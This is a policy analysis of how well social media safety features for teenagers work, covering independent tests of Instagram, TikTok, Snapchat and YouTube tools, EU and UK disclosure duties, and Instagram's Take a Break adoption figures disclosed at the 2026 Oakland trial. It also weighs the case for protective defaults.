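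Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 participants, and more than a third felt that YouTube's controls had no effect on their recommendations, according to DataEthics.eu's *Investigation Shows That YouTube’s User Controls are Ineffective*.

These figures are four years old, and YouTube may have changed its system since. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) describes a more recent but much smaller test of "Not interested" on Instagram. Researchers used a teenage avatar to reject a series of videos showing graphic injuries. Instagram kept recommending similar ones, including videos of people breaking bones. In some attempts the button had no effect, and in others the same content returned within minutes.

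The researchers published no comparison with an account that didn't press the button, so pressing it may have somewhat reduced how many of these videos Instagram showed. The result is still a concern for the UK, because Ofcom's children's code relies partly on such buttons. A 14-year-old who rejects a dieting video and sees another within minutes has little reason to press the button again.

### The 2025 test of Instagram's teen tools

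The "Not interested" test was part of a wider review led by Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer who has testified against the company in the US Senate. He worked with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. The campaign groups Fairplay, the Molly Rose Foundation and ParentsSOS were also behind the report.

The team started from Meta's list of 53 safety announcements and tested 47 of the features. Béjar ran the first round in March 2025, and the academics joined him for a second in June and July. They set up test accounts posing as teenagers, supervising parents, and adults and teenagers trying to contact or bully someone. They kept Instagram's default settings, tested the teenage accounts when new and again after two weeks, and recorded their screens.

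The researchers rated a feature red if it had disappeared, or if someone could get round it by accident or in less than three minutes. They rated it yellow if it worked but had an important limitation, and green if it worked as described with no such limitation.

| Type of feature | Tested | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted contact and bullying | 24 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Sensitive content | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
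| Time spent | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Age checks and Teen Accounts | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 47 | 30 | 9 | 8 |

More of the 47 tools may have worked than the eight rated green. Under the scoring rules, a reliable feature could get yellow just because users had to turn it on. The researchers don't seem to have applied this rule strictly, since they gave green to an activity dashboard that users activate themselves. The 30 red ratings are better evidence that tools failed, though some were for features that had been withdrawn.

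Several basic tools worked. The researchers could block an account, turn off comments, choose who could comment and "restrict" someone, which limits that person's interactions without notifying them. These are among the tools that would help the councillor most, and they are similar to those in Ofcom's codes.

Tools meant to do more did worse. Multi-block is meant to also stop new accounts that a blocked person creates, but in the test it failed to block another account on the same device. Hidden Words, which is meant to filter abusive messages, let one teenage account send another a misogynistic insult and an encouragement to suicide. Accounts on the strictest content setting still received recommendations for violent, sexual and self-harm content.

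Search protections often failed because they depended on exact wording. A search with a small spelling mistake could bring up accounts promoting eating disorders, even while Meta's AI assistant correctly identified the topic on the same screen. Misspelled searches partly test whether teenagers can get round a restriction, which matters less for someone who wants to avoid the content. But Instagram's autocomplete also suggested harmful accounts before the researchers had finished typing, so a teenager looking for something else could come across them.

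Teenagers could set only a reminder, which they could dismiss for the day, and not a firm limit on their own time. In the Indiana study, all six teenagers who tried to set an Instagram limit succeeded without help, but if this finding applies to their accounts, the reminder would not have stopped them scrolling.

In March, an adult could reply to a teenager's Story, a temporary post, to start a private chat even if the teenager did not follow them. Meta had announced a ban on such contact four years earlier. The second round of tests showed that Meta had since closed this route but had not removed the chats the researchers had already started.

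Meta said the report misrepresented its efforts on teen safety, according to an Associated Press story carried by MarketBeat. The company also said teenagers placed in Teen Accounts saw less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night.

Both sides could be right. Teen Accounts could halve the amount of sensitive content that teenagers see and still show some of it to an avatar on the strictest setting. Fairplay and its partners acknowledged that avatars can't show how often teenagers encounter harm. Meta can measure this, and could support its reply by publishing how much sensitive content comparable teenagers saw with and without the protections. The campaign groups want tougher laws, so their scoring should be examined closely, but that does not account for a recorded message that the filter should have caught.

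### Four platforms tested in 2026

Researchers at the same two universities did a follow-up study of Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. They tested 86 features between December 2025 and June 2026, with support from the campaign group Heat Initiative, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?*. In the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, the researchers say they asked of each feature, "does it work as described, and can a child realistically use it?"

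They counted 51 failures, or 59%. This total combines effectiveness with discoverability, but Northeastern University gives a breakdown that separates them:

| Result | Features |
|---|---|
| Succeeded | 35 |
| Hard to find or set up, but not broken | 8 |
| Broken | 22 |
| Broken and hard to find or set up | 12 |
| Missing, or impossible to trigger | 9 |

Judged only on effectiveness, half of the 86 features (43) failed. Making every control easy to find would have prevented only eight of the 51 failures overall.

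On all four platforms, every feature meant to prevent bullying failed. Only a third of the tools for curbing compulsive use worked. For example, when a teenage YouTube account reached its 60-minute limit for short videos, the app immediately showed options to change the limit or ignore it for the day. YouTube replied that parents can set limits their children can't bypass.

Laura Edelson, who led the research, concluded that safe defaults and the removal of risky functions both worked well. Instagram makes new teenage accounts private, and TikTok's version for under-13s has no comments or messages. A company can more easily block all messages to a child than recognise every harmful one.

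TikTok said an internal review had confirmed that its features worked as intended. Snap, which owns Snapchat, objected that researchers who deliberately tried to get past its safeguards did not represent typical users. That is a fair objection to any estimate of how often children come to harm, but a poor defence of a barrier against strangers, because an adult looking for children to contact will also try to get past it.

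New York Times reporters reproduced many of the findings. When one of them tested TikTok in late June, after the researchers had alerted the company, the app no longer suggested the harmful searches. But after the reporter ran a few searches about dieting, the suggested content filled with images celebrating extreme thinness, according to The Star. An auditor who had checked only the original search terms would have concluded that the problem was fixed.

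### What happens after a user sends a report

Reporting tools are harder to test because researchers would need harmful content to report. The Instagram review left out two features because testing them would have meant uploading such content. HateAid instead reported illegal posts that were already online, and platforms removed 57% of them.

The figures for ordinary users may be far lower. Fairplay cites Meta estimates that fewer than 1% of Instagram users report their harmful experiences and that only 2% of those who report them get help. Together, these imply that fewer than two in 10,000 people with a harmful experience get help (0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002). Fairplay does not date the estimates or define "help", so they are a weak guide to current performance. They also can't be compared directly with HateAid's 57%, because HateAid chose posts it considered illegal, while much of what upsets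 people on Instagram is lawful.

When Meta's reviewers reject a report, they may be applying the policy correctly. More than 90% of the content that users reported for bullying did not break any policy, according to the same account. In half of the most severe cases, the content looked harmless or even positive to a reviewer who didn't know the context. A classmate's comment of "nice shoes" could be part of months of bullying, but a reviewer who sees only those words has no reason to remove it.

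Better moderation alone would not help that child. The campaign groups recommend that a reporting tool offer immediate protection, whatever the moderators later decide. For example, it could offer to block the classmate in the same step. A platform could then help many people whose reports it rejects, and should count that help separately from removals.

Recipients can't report a message once it has disappeared, which leaves no evidence to review. Yet Instagram prompted a new teenage avatar to turn on disappearing messages and rewarded it with a shower of emojis for doing so.

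People may stop reporting if it seldom helps, but the available evidence does not establish this. In an October 2025 survey covered by TIME, 56% of teenage Instagram users said they had not reported harmful content or unwanted messages because they were "used to it now". Their answer could reflect how common such material is rather than disappointment with earlier reports.

### A feed control whose effects people can see

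A control is easier to trust if users can check its effect themselves. *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds* (Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) describes Pilot, a prototype built for Bluesky, a social network that lets outside developers create feeds. Users choose which feeds to draw posts from, which words or authors to include or exclude, and how to sort the results. They can also click a highlighted word or author in a post to change its priority without leaving the feed.

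With priority sorting, Pilot gives each post a score:

score = −log(2 + age in hours) + the user's weights

Newer posts therefore score higher unless the user's weights offset the difference in age. If the logarithm is natural, a post with a weight of +4 stays ahead of a brand-new post with no weight for about 107 hours. While the controls are open, a breakdown of the score above each post shows the user why the post is there.

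Seven people tried Pilot in sessions of about an hour, beginning with a tutorial. All reported a greater sense of agency, and three said that seeing immediate changes in the feed encouraged them to continue. One already knew that Bluesky allowed custom feeds but had never explored the option because it felt "invisible".

Some participants still struggled. Two found it hard to decide how much weight to give a word. One of them and another participant tried very high weights, such as 50 and 10,000, to see what would happen. A participant who wanted less politics couldn't find the right words to exclude, so she lowered the priority of certain authors instead. Another tried to remove a source of posts in a language she couldn't read, but saw no difference and moved on.

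The study shows that a detailed control can work inside a real feed, but not that most people would use it. Six of the seven participants worked or studied in science and technology, and all were confident with technology. The study had no comparison group, and the placebo studies are a reason to be cautious about participants' reports of greater agency. Participants could at least see whether a word they had excluded was gone, while users of YouTube's "Not interested" button cannot easily tell whether it has worked.

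Pilot's filters match exact words, so misspellings would get past them, as they got past Instagram's search protections. Even a filter that worked perfectly could leave the councillor less safe. If she excluded posts containing her street's name, she would not see the next threat that mentioned it and would not know to report it.

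## What platforms must disclose about their safety features, and what the figures hide

Outside researchers need test accounts, volunteers and months of work to learn what a platform could look up in its own records. Meta, for example, can count how many teenagers have opened an Instagram setting, turned it on and later turned it off. The law makes platforms disclose some information about their safety features, with different duties serving different audiences. Users need to know that a feature exists and how to use it, the public needs to know how well it performs, and a regulator may need internal data that the company would not publish.

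A company can serve one of these audiences well and another badly. A clear help page shows the councillor how to block someone, but it doesn't include how many people have done so.

### What platforms must tell their users

Most duties to inform users concern the terms of service. Article 14 of the DSA requires platforms to describe their moderation tools and complaints procedures in their terms. Very large platforms must also publish a short summary of their terms, including the remedies available to users. In the UK, platforms must explain in their terms how they handle complaints, and children must also be able to find this explanation easily. Category 1 services will also have to state there which control features they offer adults and how to use them, and summarise their user empowerment assessment.

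Few people are likely to learn about a feature from the terms of service. In one of Ofcom's trials, hardly any children clicked a small link to a help centre, and terms of service are usually longer and duller than a help centre. A platform can meet the duty with a paragraph that hardly anyone reads, because neither law expressly requires it to check whether users know about the feature.

### What the EU's transparency reports count

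Article 15 of the DSA requires intermediaries, except small companies, to publish a report on their content moderation at least once a year. Hosting services must state how many notices they received under Article 16, what type of illegal content the notices alleged, what action they took and their median time for taking it. Online platforms must also state how many complaints they received about their decisions and how many decisions they reversed.

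Article 24 also requires a platform to report disputes that users took to independent settlement bodies and accounts it suspended for misuse, such as repeatedly sending unfounded notices. Under Article 42, very large platforms must report every six months and give details of their moderation staff for each official EU language.

Platforms at first chose their own formats, which made their reports hard to compare. The Commission then set common templates. Platforms have had to collect data for these templates since July 2025, and the first reports using them were due in early 2026. Platforms should now at least use the same categories when they count notices about hate speech.

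Because these reports are about moderation, they don't have to include how many people block accounts, filter content or set time limits. Even for reporting tools, they count only the notices people send, so they miss anyone who gave up when Meta's old form suggested seeing a lawyer. A platform with an off-putting form may receive fewer notices and look safer than a rival with a simple one. Facebook's hidden form in Germany probably kept its count of legal complaints low too. If Meta's new form works, the number of notices it receives should rise in 2027, and readers could mistake that for a rise in illegal content.

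The median can also hide slow decisions. If a platform decides 51 of 100 notices within a day and takes 90 days to decide each of the other 49, its median time is no more than a day. Notices still awaiting a decision have no decision time to include, so the slowest cases may be missing from the figure.

Platforms must also send the Commission their reasons for restricting content, and the Commission publishes those reasons in a database. If a platform removes the threat against the councillor, that decision should appear there, but a decision to reject her report won't, because it doesn't restrict any content.

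Very large platforms must also publish their risk assessments and independent audits. These could include uptake figures, but Article 42 doesn't require platforms to include them, and platforms can remove confidential information before publication.

### What Ofcom can require

The UK Act leaves Ofcom to decide which figures each platform must publish. Each year, Ofcom must send every service on its register, whatever its category, a transparency notice specifying what the service has to report to the public. Discord and Twitch will therefore have to report, even though they have no duty to offer adults content filters.

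Ofcom chooses what platforms must disclose from a long list in the Act, which includes systems for reporting content and tools that help users manage risks. It could therefore require TikTok to publish how many adults have turned on a filter and how many have turned it off again. But the Act doesn't require Ofcom to ask for these figures, and the disclosure system is still new.

Section 160 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* separately requires the regulator, Ofcom, to publish a report on how platforms and search services let people report content and make complaints. Ofcom must take account of users' experiences, including how clear and easy to follow the procedures are and whether companies respond appropriately and in time. Ofcom must consult groups that represent users and children, among others, and may recommend improvements.

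The report must also include advice to the government on whether to require platforms to offer alternative dispute resolution, a way to settle complaints outside court. Depending on its terms, such a scheme could give the councillor somewhere to take a report that a platform has rejected, which UK law doesn't now guarantee. The report is due within two years of section 160 of the Act coming into force, and the Secretary of State then has three months to respond.

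Section 160 comes closer than any other transparency duty discussed here to requiring an assessment of whether people can use a reporting tool. But it covers only reporting and complaints, so Ofcom could fulfil it without looking at content filters or time limits. It also doesn't oblige any company to publish its own figures.

Regulators can get more data than platforms publish. Article 40 of the DSA entitles the Commission and national coordinators to the data they need to check a very large platform's compliance, and approved researchers can apply for some data. Ofcom can also demand information from companies, and X already sends the regulator quarterly figures.

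| Duty | Main audience | Must the platform publish uptake? |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service and summaries | Users | No |
| DSA transparency reports | Public | No, although they count notices and complaints |
| DSA risk assessments and audits | Public and regulators | No, although a company may include it |
| UK transparency notices | Public | Only if Ofcom asks for it |
| Section 160 report | Public, Parliament and government | No, because Ofcom writes the report |
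| Regulators' requests for data | Regulators | No, although the regulator may obtain it |

None of these duties automatically requires a platform to publish the share of eligible users who use a safety feature. Companies can mostly choose which figures about their tools to announce.

### The "Take a Break" figures

A trial in Oakland, California, made public two figures that Meta had chosen not to announce. The trial began on 18 August 2026, according to the California Attorney General. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to hook children and of hiding the dangers, which Meta denied.

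Part of the case concerned "Take a Break", an Instagram feature that reminds people to stop scrolling after a set time. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, announced it in a blog post on 7 December 2021, the day before he testified to Congress about social media's effects on young people. The post said that "once teens set the reminders, more than 90% of them keep them on" (quoted in eNCA's *Instagram chief admits touting teen safety tool*, 2026).

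Internal documents shown in court put the adoption rate at 1.8% for Instagram's Take a Break feature and 8.7% for Quiet Mode, which silences notifications and launched in 2023. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) describes the 1.8% as the share of teenagers who used Take a Break "at one point", without giving a date.

The two Take a Break figures are compatible because they are percentages of different groups. If 1.8% of 1,000 teenagers on Instagram turn on the reminder, that is 18 people. If 90% of those 18 keep it on, about 16 still have it. The blog post's 90% leaves out the other 982, who never used the reminder.

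The 1.8% might instead include only teenagers who had the reminder on when Meta checked. In that case, about 20 of the 1,000 would have turned it on and 18 would have kept it on. On either reading, at least 980 never turned it on.

The 90% figure is the share of teenagers who kept the reminder after turning it on, so it doesn't show how many people the feature reached. It would be the same if 500 teenagers had turned on the reminder and 450 had kept it. The Next Web's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less* also distinguishes retention, the share who keep a feature, from adoption, the share who ever use it.

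More people used Quiet Mode, about 87 in every 1,000 if its figure also refers to teenagers. On these figures, at most 105 in every 1,000 teenagers used either feature, and fewer if some used both, so about nine in ten used neither.

High retention is also to be expected from such a small group. A teenager who finds and sets an optional reminder probably wants it more than most of her classmates do, so her keeping it is weak evidence that they would. A reminder that stays on doesn't prove that anyone took a break either, since a teenager could dismiss it every evening.

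The adoption rate is also limited, because it measures how many teenagers used Take a Break, not whether it worked. The states still treated it as evidence that the feature was ineffective. Take a Break might have worked well for the 18 teenagers who used it, and Meta could have tested that by comparing their time on the app with that of similar teenagers who did not. But with so few users, even a very effective reminder could not have done much for teenagers as a whole.

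### How Meta explained the low figure

Mosseri told the court that the reminders "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped", and that he wished Instagram had fixed the feature sooner. He called early usage disappointingly low but said it had since improved significantly. Instagram turned the feature on by default when it introduced Teen Accounts in late 2024, which in his view made the early figure "entirely moot".

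Colorado's lawyer, Jason Slothouber, replied that this change came after the states sued in 2023. He asked whether parents could have known at the time that only 1–2% of teenagers would use the feature, and whether Meta had ever disclosed the figure. Mosseri confirmed that they could not have known and that Meta had not disclosed it.

Instagram later turned the reminder on by default, so the 1.8% is a poor guide to how many teenagers have it today. But a parent who read the blog post in 2021 and concluded that the feature was popular might have set it up herself if she had known how few teenagers had done so. Otherwise, she would have had to wait almost three years for Instagram to turn it on for her child.

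Mosseri also objected to the lawyer's focus on a single feature, according to *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026). He said there were "no silver bullets" and that Instagram had launched many features that were meant to have a combined effect. He distinguished between giving parents good information and letting lawyers or reporters take small pieces from much longer documents. His concern is reasonable for an undated percentage, but Meta had itself chosen one favourable percentage from its early tests. It could have avoided the problem by publishing both figures with their dates.

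Other witnesses suggested that Meta understood why uptake was low. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, did not know the figures but accepted that the company "knew adoption rates would be lower" for tools that were off by default. George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's well-being team, testified that Quiet Mode was hard to find. He said that his team had asked to turn the features on automatically for younger teenagers, but that managers refused because of the expected effect on how much people used Instagram.

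If that account is right, Meta had internal evidence about how easy the tool was to find, and no press release or transparency report would have disclosed it. A regulator that asked only for the number of users would have missed it too. The regulator would also need to ask for research on why people didn't use the tool, and for any tests of a different design.

Internal records may also be incomplete. Slothouber showed Mosseri messages in which staff discussed a presentation they were preparing for him about problematic content that teenagers saw. Meta's lawyers had advised them to limit the data in it because of his "litigation exposure". Mosseri said he had not known about the exchange and that it made sense for staff to want the information to be accurate. A regulator that receives only the documents prepared for senior executives could therefore learn less than one that can examine the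 underlying data.

### The settlement and its confidential audits

Meta settled on 26 August, the day after Mosseri's first testimony. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports guaranteed payments of about $12 billion and a possible total of $17.1 billion. Most of the difference depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations. The judge quickly approved the deal, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

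Meta admitted no wrongdoing and the jury never reached a verdict, so the case did not settle whether advertising the 90% figure without the adoption rate broke consumer protection law. Another company could still publish a similar figure and argue that it is accurate.

The settlement requires Meta to limit teenagers' access at night, offer them a chronological feed and show prompts intended to reduce excessive use, among other changes. An independent auditor will check whether Meta makes these changes. It will have access to staff, systems, internal documents and raw data, and can report concerns directly to a committee of up to six attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding.

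This is much stronger access to Instagram's data than the public has ever had, but the states apparently must keep the audit reports confidential. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the public would probably not see the data and that parents could not use it to decide whether the platform was safe enough for their children.

Staff may speak more openly to an auditor if the audit is confidential, and publishing a detailed account of how a filter fails could help people get round it. Neither reason for confidentiality applies to a figure such as the share of 15-year-olds who have a reminder turned on, so the auditor could publish figures like this while keeping the technical details private.

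Arturo Béjar, who led the 2025 test of Instagram's teen tools and testified at the trial, wanted the settlement to include "effectiveness obligations", with someone independent measuring the harm young people experience. Meta would then have to show both that it had introduced a feature and that teenagers' experiences had changed.

### What companies say about features for young people

The Take a Break post was one of hundreds of public statements platforms have made about protecting young people. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features*, published in December 2025, examined such statements by Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat.

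The researchers collected 1,952 press releases and 376 help or safety articles from 2019 to 2024. They kept the 271 that dealt with young people, online safety and a technical feature, then followed the links in these to bring the total to 352. Two researchers then extracted every description of a feature and grouped the features into 30 types, such as message restrictions and time limits.

About 31% of the mentions concerned what young people see and 27% contact with other people. Only 3% concerned who can get onto the platform, which includes age checks. These percentages measure publicity, so they don't measure how much work companies put into each area or how well any feature performs.

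The researchers then found three problems in how companies described the features, each of which would make it harder for a parent to know what protection a child has.

First, it can be unclear whether a feature is available. Meta announced that its nudity protection for messages was "rolling out globally", while a help page said it might not be available in the reader's location. The feature works in the background, so a family can't easily check whether their child's account has it.

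Companies were also unclear about how features work. TikTok described a restricted mode, content levels, keyword filters and maturity scores without explaining how they fit together. It extended default private accounts from ages 13–15 to everyone under 18 without pointing out or explaining the change. A parent who had read the older announcement could think her 16-year-old's new account would be public.

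The third problem is a lack of evidence that features reduce harm. YouTube announced that new software would detect and remove twice as many predatory comments, but gave no starting figure. To use invented percentages, its claim would be true whether the share of these comments caught rose from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 90%.

The study also has limits. One researcher did the first round of coding for these problems and discussed it with a second. The researchers deliberately read the statements critically, and they didn't test the features. They also didn't count how often each problem occurred, so the results can't show whether most claims are vague or which company is worst.

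The researchers left out reports that companies write for regulators, including those under the DSA, because they were studying what families read. Those reports could contain some of the missing evidence, but the DSA's transparency reports don't have to include evidence on most of these features, and a parent is unlikely to search a moderation report to learn how a time limit works.

### Five numbers for judging a feature

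An outsider could judge most safety features from five numbers: how many people are eligible for the feature, know about it, start using it, complete the steps, and are still protected later. The Oakland evidence includes only some of these numbers for Take a Break.

| Number | For a reporting tool | For a break reminder | Take a Break, per 1,000 teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | People who saw something they wanted to report | Teenagers who can use the reminder | 1,000 |
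| Aware | Those who knew they could report it | Those who knew the reminder existed | Unknown |
| Starting | Those who opened the form | Those who opened the setting | Unknown |
| Completing | Those who sent the report | Those who turned the reminder on | About 18 to 20 |
| Still protected later | Those for whom the abuse had stopped a month later | Those who still had the reminder and spent less time on the app than similar teenagers | At most 16 to 18 |

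The two unknown numbers would help explain the low uptake. If only 30 of the 1,000 knew about the reminder, Instagram needed to tell more people. If 600 knew but only 25 opened the setting, the setting may have been hard to find, or most may not have wanted the reminder. If 400 opened the setting and only 18 turned the reminder on, the screen may have put them off.

The last number in the table is an upper limit because the blog post gave only the share of teenagers who kept the reminder on. It did not report how long they kept it on or whether they used Instagram less.

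Platforms can take most of these figures from their own records. They would need surveys, like the one Charnsethikul and colleagues ran on privacy settings, to find out who knew about a feature. For a reporting tool, they would also have to ask users whether they had wanted to report something.

A company should publish all five figures as numbers of people, because a percentage alone lets it choose the most flattering denominator. It should also give the date and break the figures down by age, because many 17-year-olds may use a reminder that has reached hardly any 13-year-olds.

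## Whether protection should depend on settings or on defaults

Instagram offered its "Take a Break" reminder as an optional setting for nearly three years, and only about one teenager in 55 used it. In September 2024 the company turned it on for teenagers automatically. The argument for doing the same with other protections has four premises:

1. Most people leave settings as they find them.
2. The people most at risk are no likelier than others to change them.
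3. Defaults change behaviour more than information does.
4. A default that people can reverse costs little to those who don't want it.

If all four are true, turning protection on by default will reach far more of the people who need it than offering a setting, and will hardly inconvenience anyone else.

### How well the premises hold up

Strong evidence shows that most people leave settings alone. In Ofcom's largest trial of defaults, 92% of those who reviewed their settings changed nothing, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025) cite earlier research with similar findings. But nearly a third of the children on VidScroll rejected the safer option even when it was preselected.

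The premise about people at risk is mostly an assumption, because none of Ofcom's trials measured it. One argument for it is that harm can occur before anyone thinks to look for a setting. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) describes Amnesty International research in which a child's TikTok account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. But upsetting experiences also lead some people to use settings, as they did for many of the adults who turned on the filter on WeConnect.

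The argument holds even if this premise isn't strictly true. If the teenagers at greatest risk had been five times as likely as average to turn on Take a Break, only 9% of them (5 × 1.8%) would have used it.

Defaults affect which settings people end up with. Preselecting the safer option raised the share of children who chose it by 15 percentage points, while almost nobody followed the small link to a help centre. Whether a default also changes what happens to people depends on the feature. A private account keeps strangers out without the user doing anything, but a teenager can dismiss a break reminder each time it appears, whoever turned it on.

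The weakest claim is that a reversible default does little harm. A confusing menu can make a filter as hard to turn off as to turn on. The default also leaves people worse off if they would prefer the other setting but never change it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 out of 100 people want a protection, 60 don't, and one in ten of those with the wrong setting corrects it. If the protection is off by default, 36 people who want it go without. If it is on by default, 54 people have a protection they don't want. The protective default is better only if going without a wanted protection is more than 1.5 times as bad as having an unwanted one (54 ÷ 36).

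Most people would probably accept a much higher ratio for a setting that stops strangers contacting a 13-year-old, but they might not for a filter that hides heated political arguments from an adult. The argument therefore depends on a judgement about harm as well as evidence about behaviour.

### The EU guidelines on children's accounts

Article 28 of the DSA requires online platforms that minors can use to give those minors a high level of privacy, safety and security, unless the platform belongs to a small company. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain what it expects. A platform that bans minors in its terms but does nothing effective to keep them out is still covered.

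The guidelines largely accept the argument for defaults. As a minimum, every minor's account should start with these settings:

- only accounts the child has accepted can see their posts, message them, tag them or comment
- location, microphone, camera and contact syncing are off
- autoplay and the hosting of live streams are off
- push notifications are off, and stay off during sleeping hours even if the child turns them on for the day
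- like counts, streaks, typing indicators and read receipts are off
- recommendations of other accounts are off, as are filters that may harm body image.

Children can change many of these settings, but the platform should not encourage them to. It should let them choose between a temporary and a permanent change, warn them of the consequences, and offer an easy way to undo it, such as a one-click reset. If a child turns on location sharing, it should switch off again when the session ends.

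The platform should also remind the child from time to time that they can return to the default. This is awkward because Article 25 lists repeated requests to reconsider a choice as an example of a practice the Commission might address. The Commission evidently accepts some pressure when it leads towards safety. It doesn't specify how often the reminders should appear, so a platform could show them so often that children get irritated and ignore them.

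The guidelines recommend that some protections apply whatever settings a child selects. Strangers should never be able to find or contact the child easily, and the platform should never suggest the child's account to adults. The guidelines also recommend that minors not be exposed to endless scrolling, which is stricter than turning it off by default. For feeds, they recommend only that a platform offering a feed not based on profiling assess whether to make it the default.

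Unlike Ofcom's codes, the guidelines are not a safe harbour, because following them doesn't guarantee compliance. But the European Commission has committed itself to applying them and has begun to. *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 24 July, objected that minors could make their accounts public, so that even people without TikTok could see their videos. The Commission wants those videos to be visible by default only to TikTok users the child has accepted. It would let older minors choose a wider audience on TikTok, but never outside it, and it wants TikTok to stop recommending any minor's videos in the "For You" feed.

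TikTok replied that teenagers' accounts have more than 50 preset safety features and are private by default, according to a Reuters report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. But a Commission spokesperson, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that children aged 13 to 15 could "easily" make their accounts public, and that default settings had to be effective. Malta's data protection authority (IDPC) adds in *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) that strangers can find even private accounts through other users' lists of followers.

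### The findings on addictive design

Two other sets of preliminary findings, which apply to adults as well as children, concern features that keep people watching. The European Commission published *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) on 6 February and *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) on 10 July. Both cover infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, which the Commission believes can put users into "autopilot mode". It also criticised both companies for disregarding information about how much minors used their apps at night.

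| | TikTok | Instagram and Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Time-limit tools | Easy to dismiss and add little friction | Easy to dismiss, including those on by default for teenagers |
| Parental controls | Require extra time and skills from parents | Work only if parents have the expertise and put in the time and effort |
| Infinite scroll and autoplay | Disable features such as infinite scroll "over time" | Turn both off by default |
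| Other changes suggested | Effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and a different recommender system | Effective screen-time breaks and a recommender system less focused on engagement |

The Commission's criticism of tools that were on by default shows that it does not regard every default as protection. A break reminder reaches more teenagers when it is on by default, but the Commission found no meaningful reduction in teenagers' use of the apps. Its criticism of parental controls also weakens the case for leaving the decision to families, since a child whose parents have little time or technical knowledge gets less protection.

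TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). Meta said they didn't properly account for its efforts to protect teenagers and pointed to Teen Accounts. A Commission official answered that teenagers could easily dismiss those protections too, according to The Next Web's *The EU says autoplay and infinite scroll are illegal* (2026). That headline is overstated, because the Commission has not made a final finding against either company.

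The companies also have a serious legal argument. Slaughter and May (2026) point out that the DSA neither defines nor expressly prohibits addictive design, and that the Commission has been planning a separate Digital Fairness Act to deal with it. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) also describes the legal basis of the Meta findings as contestable. The Commission relies on the duties of very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. Those duties are broad enough to cover the design of a feed, but a company in 2023 couldn't have learned from them how hard a screen-time break should be to dismiss. The Article 28 guidelines give clearer notice, though only for minors.

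Both cases remained at the preliminary stage in mid-November 2026. On 6 November the European Commission had added a further case against TikTok over repeated recommendations of content about subjects such as sadness and body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). TikTok defended its settings, saying that it gives users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience", according to Dittmer, but the Commission's objection concerns what happens to people who never use those settings.

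### Teen Accounts as a company's default

Instagram's Teen Accounts are the best-known set of protective defaults that a company has adopted itself. Instagram places teenagers in them automatically, makes their accounts private, restricts messages from strangers and applies its strictest content setting. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen these protections.

Teen Accounts do more to increase the use of safety features than to make them effective. They enrol teenagers automatically, but a teenager gains little from a content filter that failed when researchers tested it.

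Meta's August 2026 settlement with US states adds firmer restrictions. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teenagers who reach a two-hour daily limit across Meta's platforms can use only direct messages and settings. Another restriction locks them out from midnight to 6 a.m., except for sending messages. Only a parent can lift these limits, so for teenagers they are closer to rules than to defaults.

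The settlement leaves some other protections as options. Teenagers will have to choose a chronological feed or turn off autoplay themselves (Electronic Frontier Foundation [EFF], 2026). Meta must place these controls within three gestures, label them clearly and make them visible without scrolling. This should make the controls easier to find, but most teenagers will probably keep the profiled feed. The policy researcher Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat calls leaving the chronological feed optional "a major missed opportunity", since few people change their defaults (Jackson, 2026).

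### Preferences that people don't restore

The evidence that people keep whatever setting they are given also supports an objection to protective defaults, because people may keep a filter they don't want. In Ofcom's trial, nearly half the adults who kept every messaging protection said they would want messages from strangers. A regulator who counted them as satisfied would be making the same mistake as a company that treats low uptake of optional filters as low demand.

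Adam Mosseri made a version of this argument in court. He said that "Most teens didn't want" Take a Break, but that Instagram had gone ahead with it anyway (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). He may be right, but low use of an optional reminder can't show that most teens didn't want it.

Autoplay is also a default, and people who never turned it off haven't necessarily chosen it, so the objection does not favour leaving things as they are. Unless the platform makes everyone decide, it has to pick a starting point, and it may earn more from one than from another. The objection is a better argument for requiring platforms to make a protective default easy to reverse and to check whether the people who keep it want it.

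That demand is hardest to meet when users must give something up to reverse a default. Under the US settlement, a teenager who wants more than two hours a day must link their account to a parent's. EFF reports that the parent can then see the usernames of the teenager's contacts and of people who message the teenager, and is told about repeated searches on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A teenager with a hostile parent would have to give up a lot of privacy for another half-hour.

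### Lawful speech and age checks

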